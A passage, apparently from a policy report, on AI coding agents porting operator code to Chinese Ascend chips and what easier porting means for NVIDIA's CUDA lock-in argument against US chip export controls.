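Chinese laboratories have skilled people but less access to the strongest agents. Shan and colleagues report that most of AMD's best engineers, including its teams for distributed inference, work in Shanghai. However, Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models since September 2025. Chinese companies have strong open models of their own. In the only comparison on Chinese chips, an agent using the Chinese model GLM-5.0 solved far fewer operators than Claude Code did, but the two agents worked differently, so the model may explain only part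 of the gap.

Easier porting also weakens one argument for relaxing the export controls. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that selling chips to China keeps its developers using American technology. This depends on CUDA being hard to leave. If agents can move a laboratory's code to Ascend in weeks, the laboratory can use NVIDIA's chips while they are available and switch when enough domestic ones arrive.
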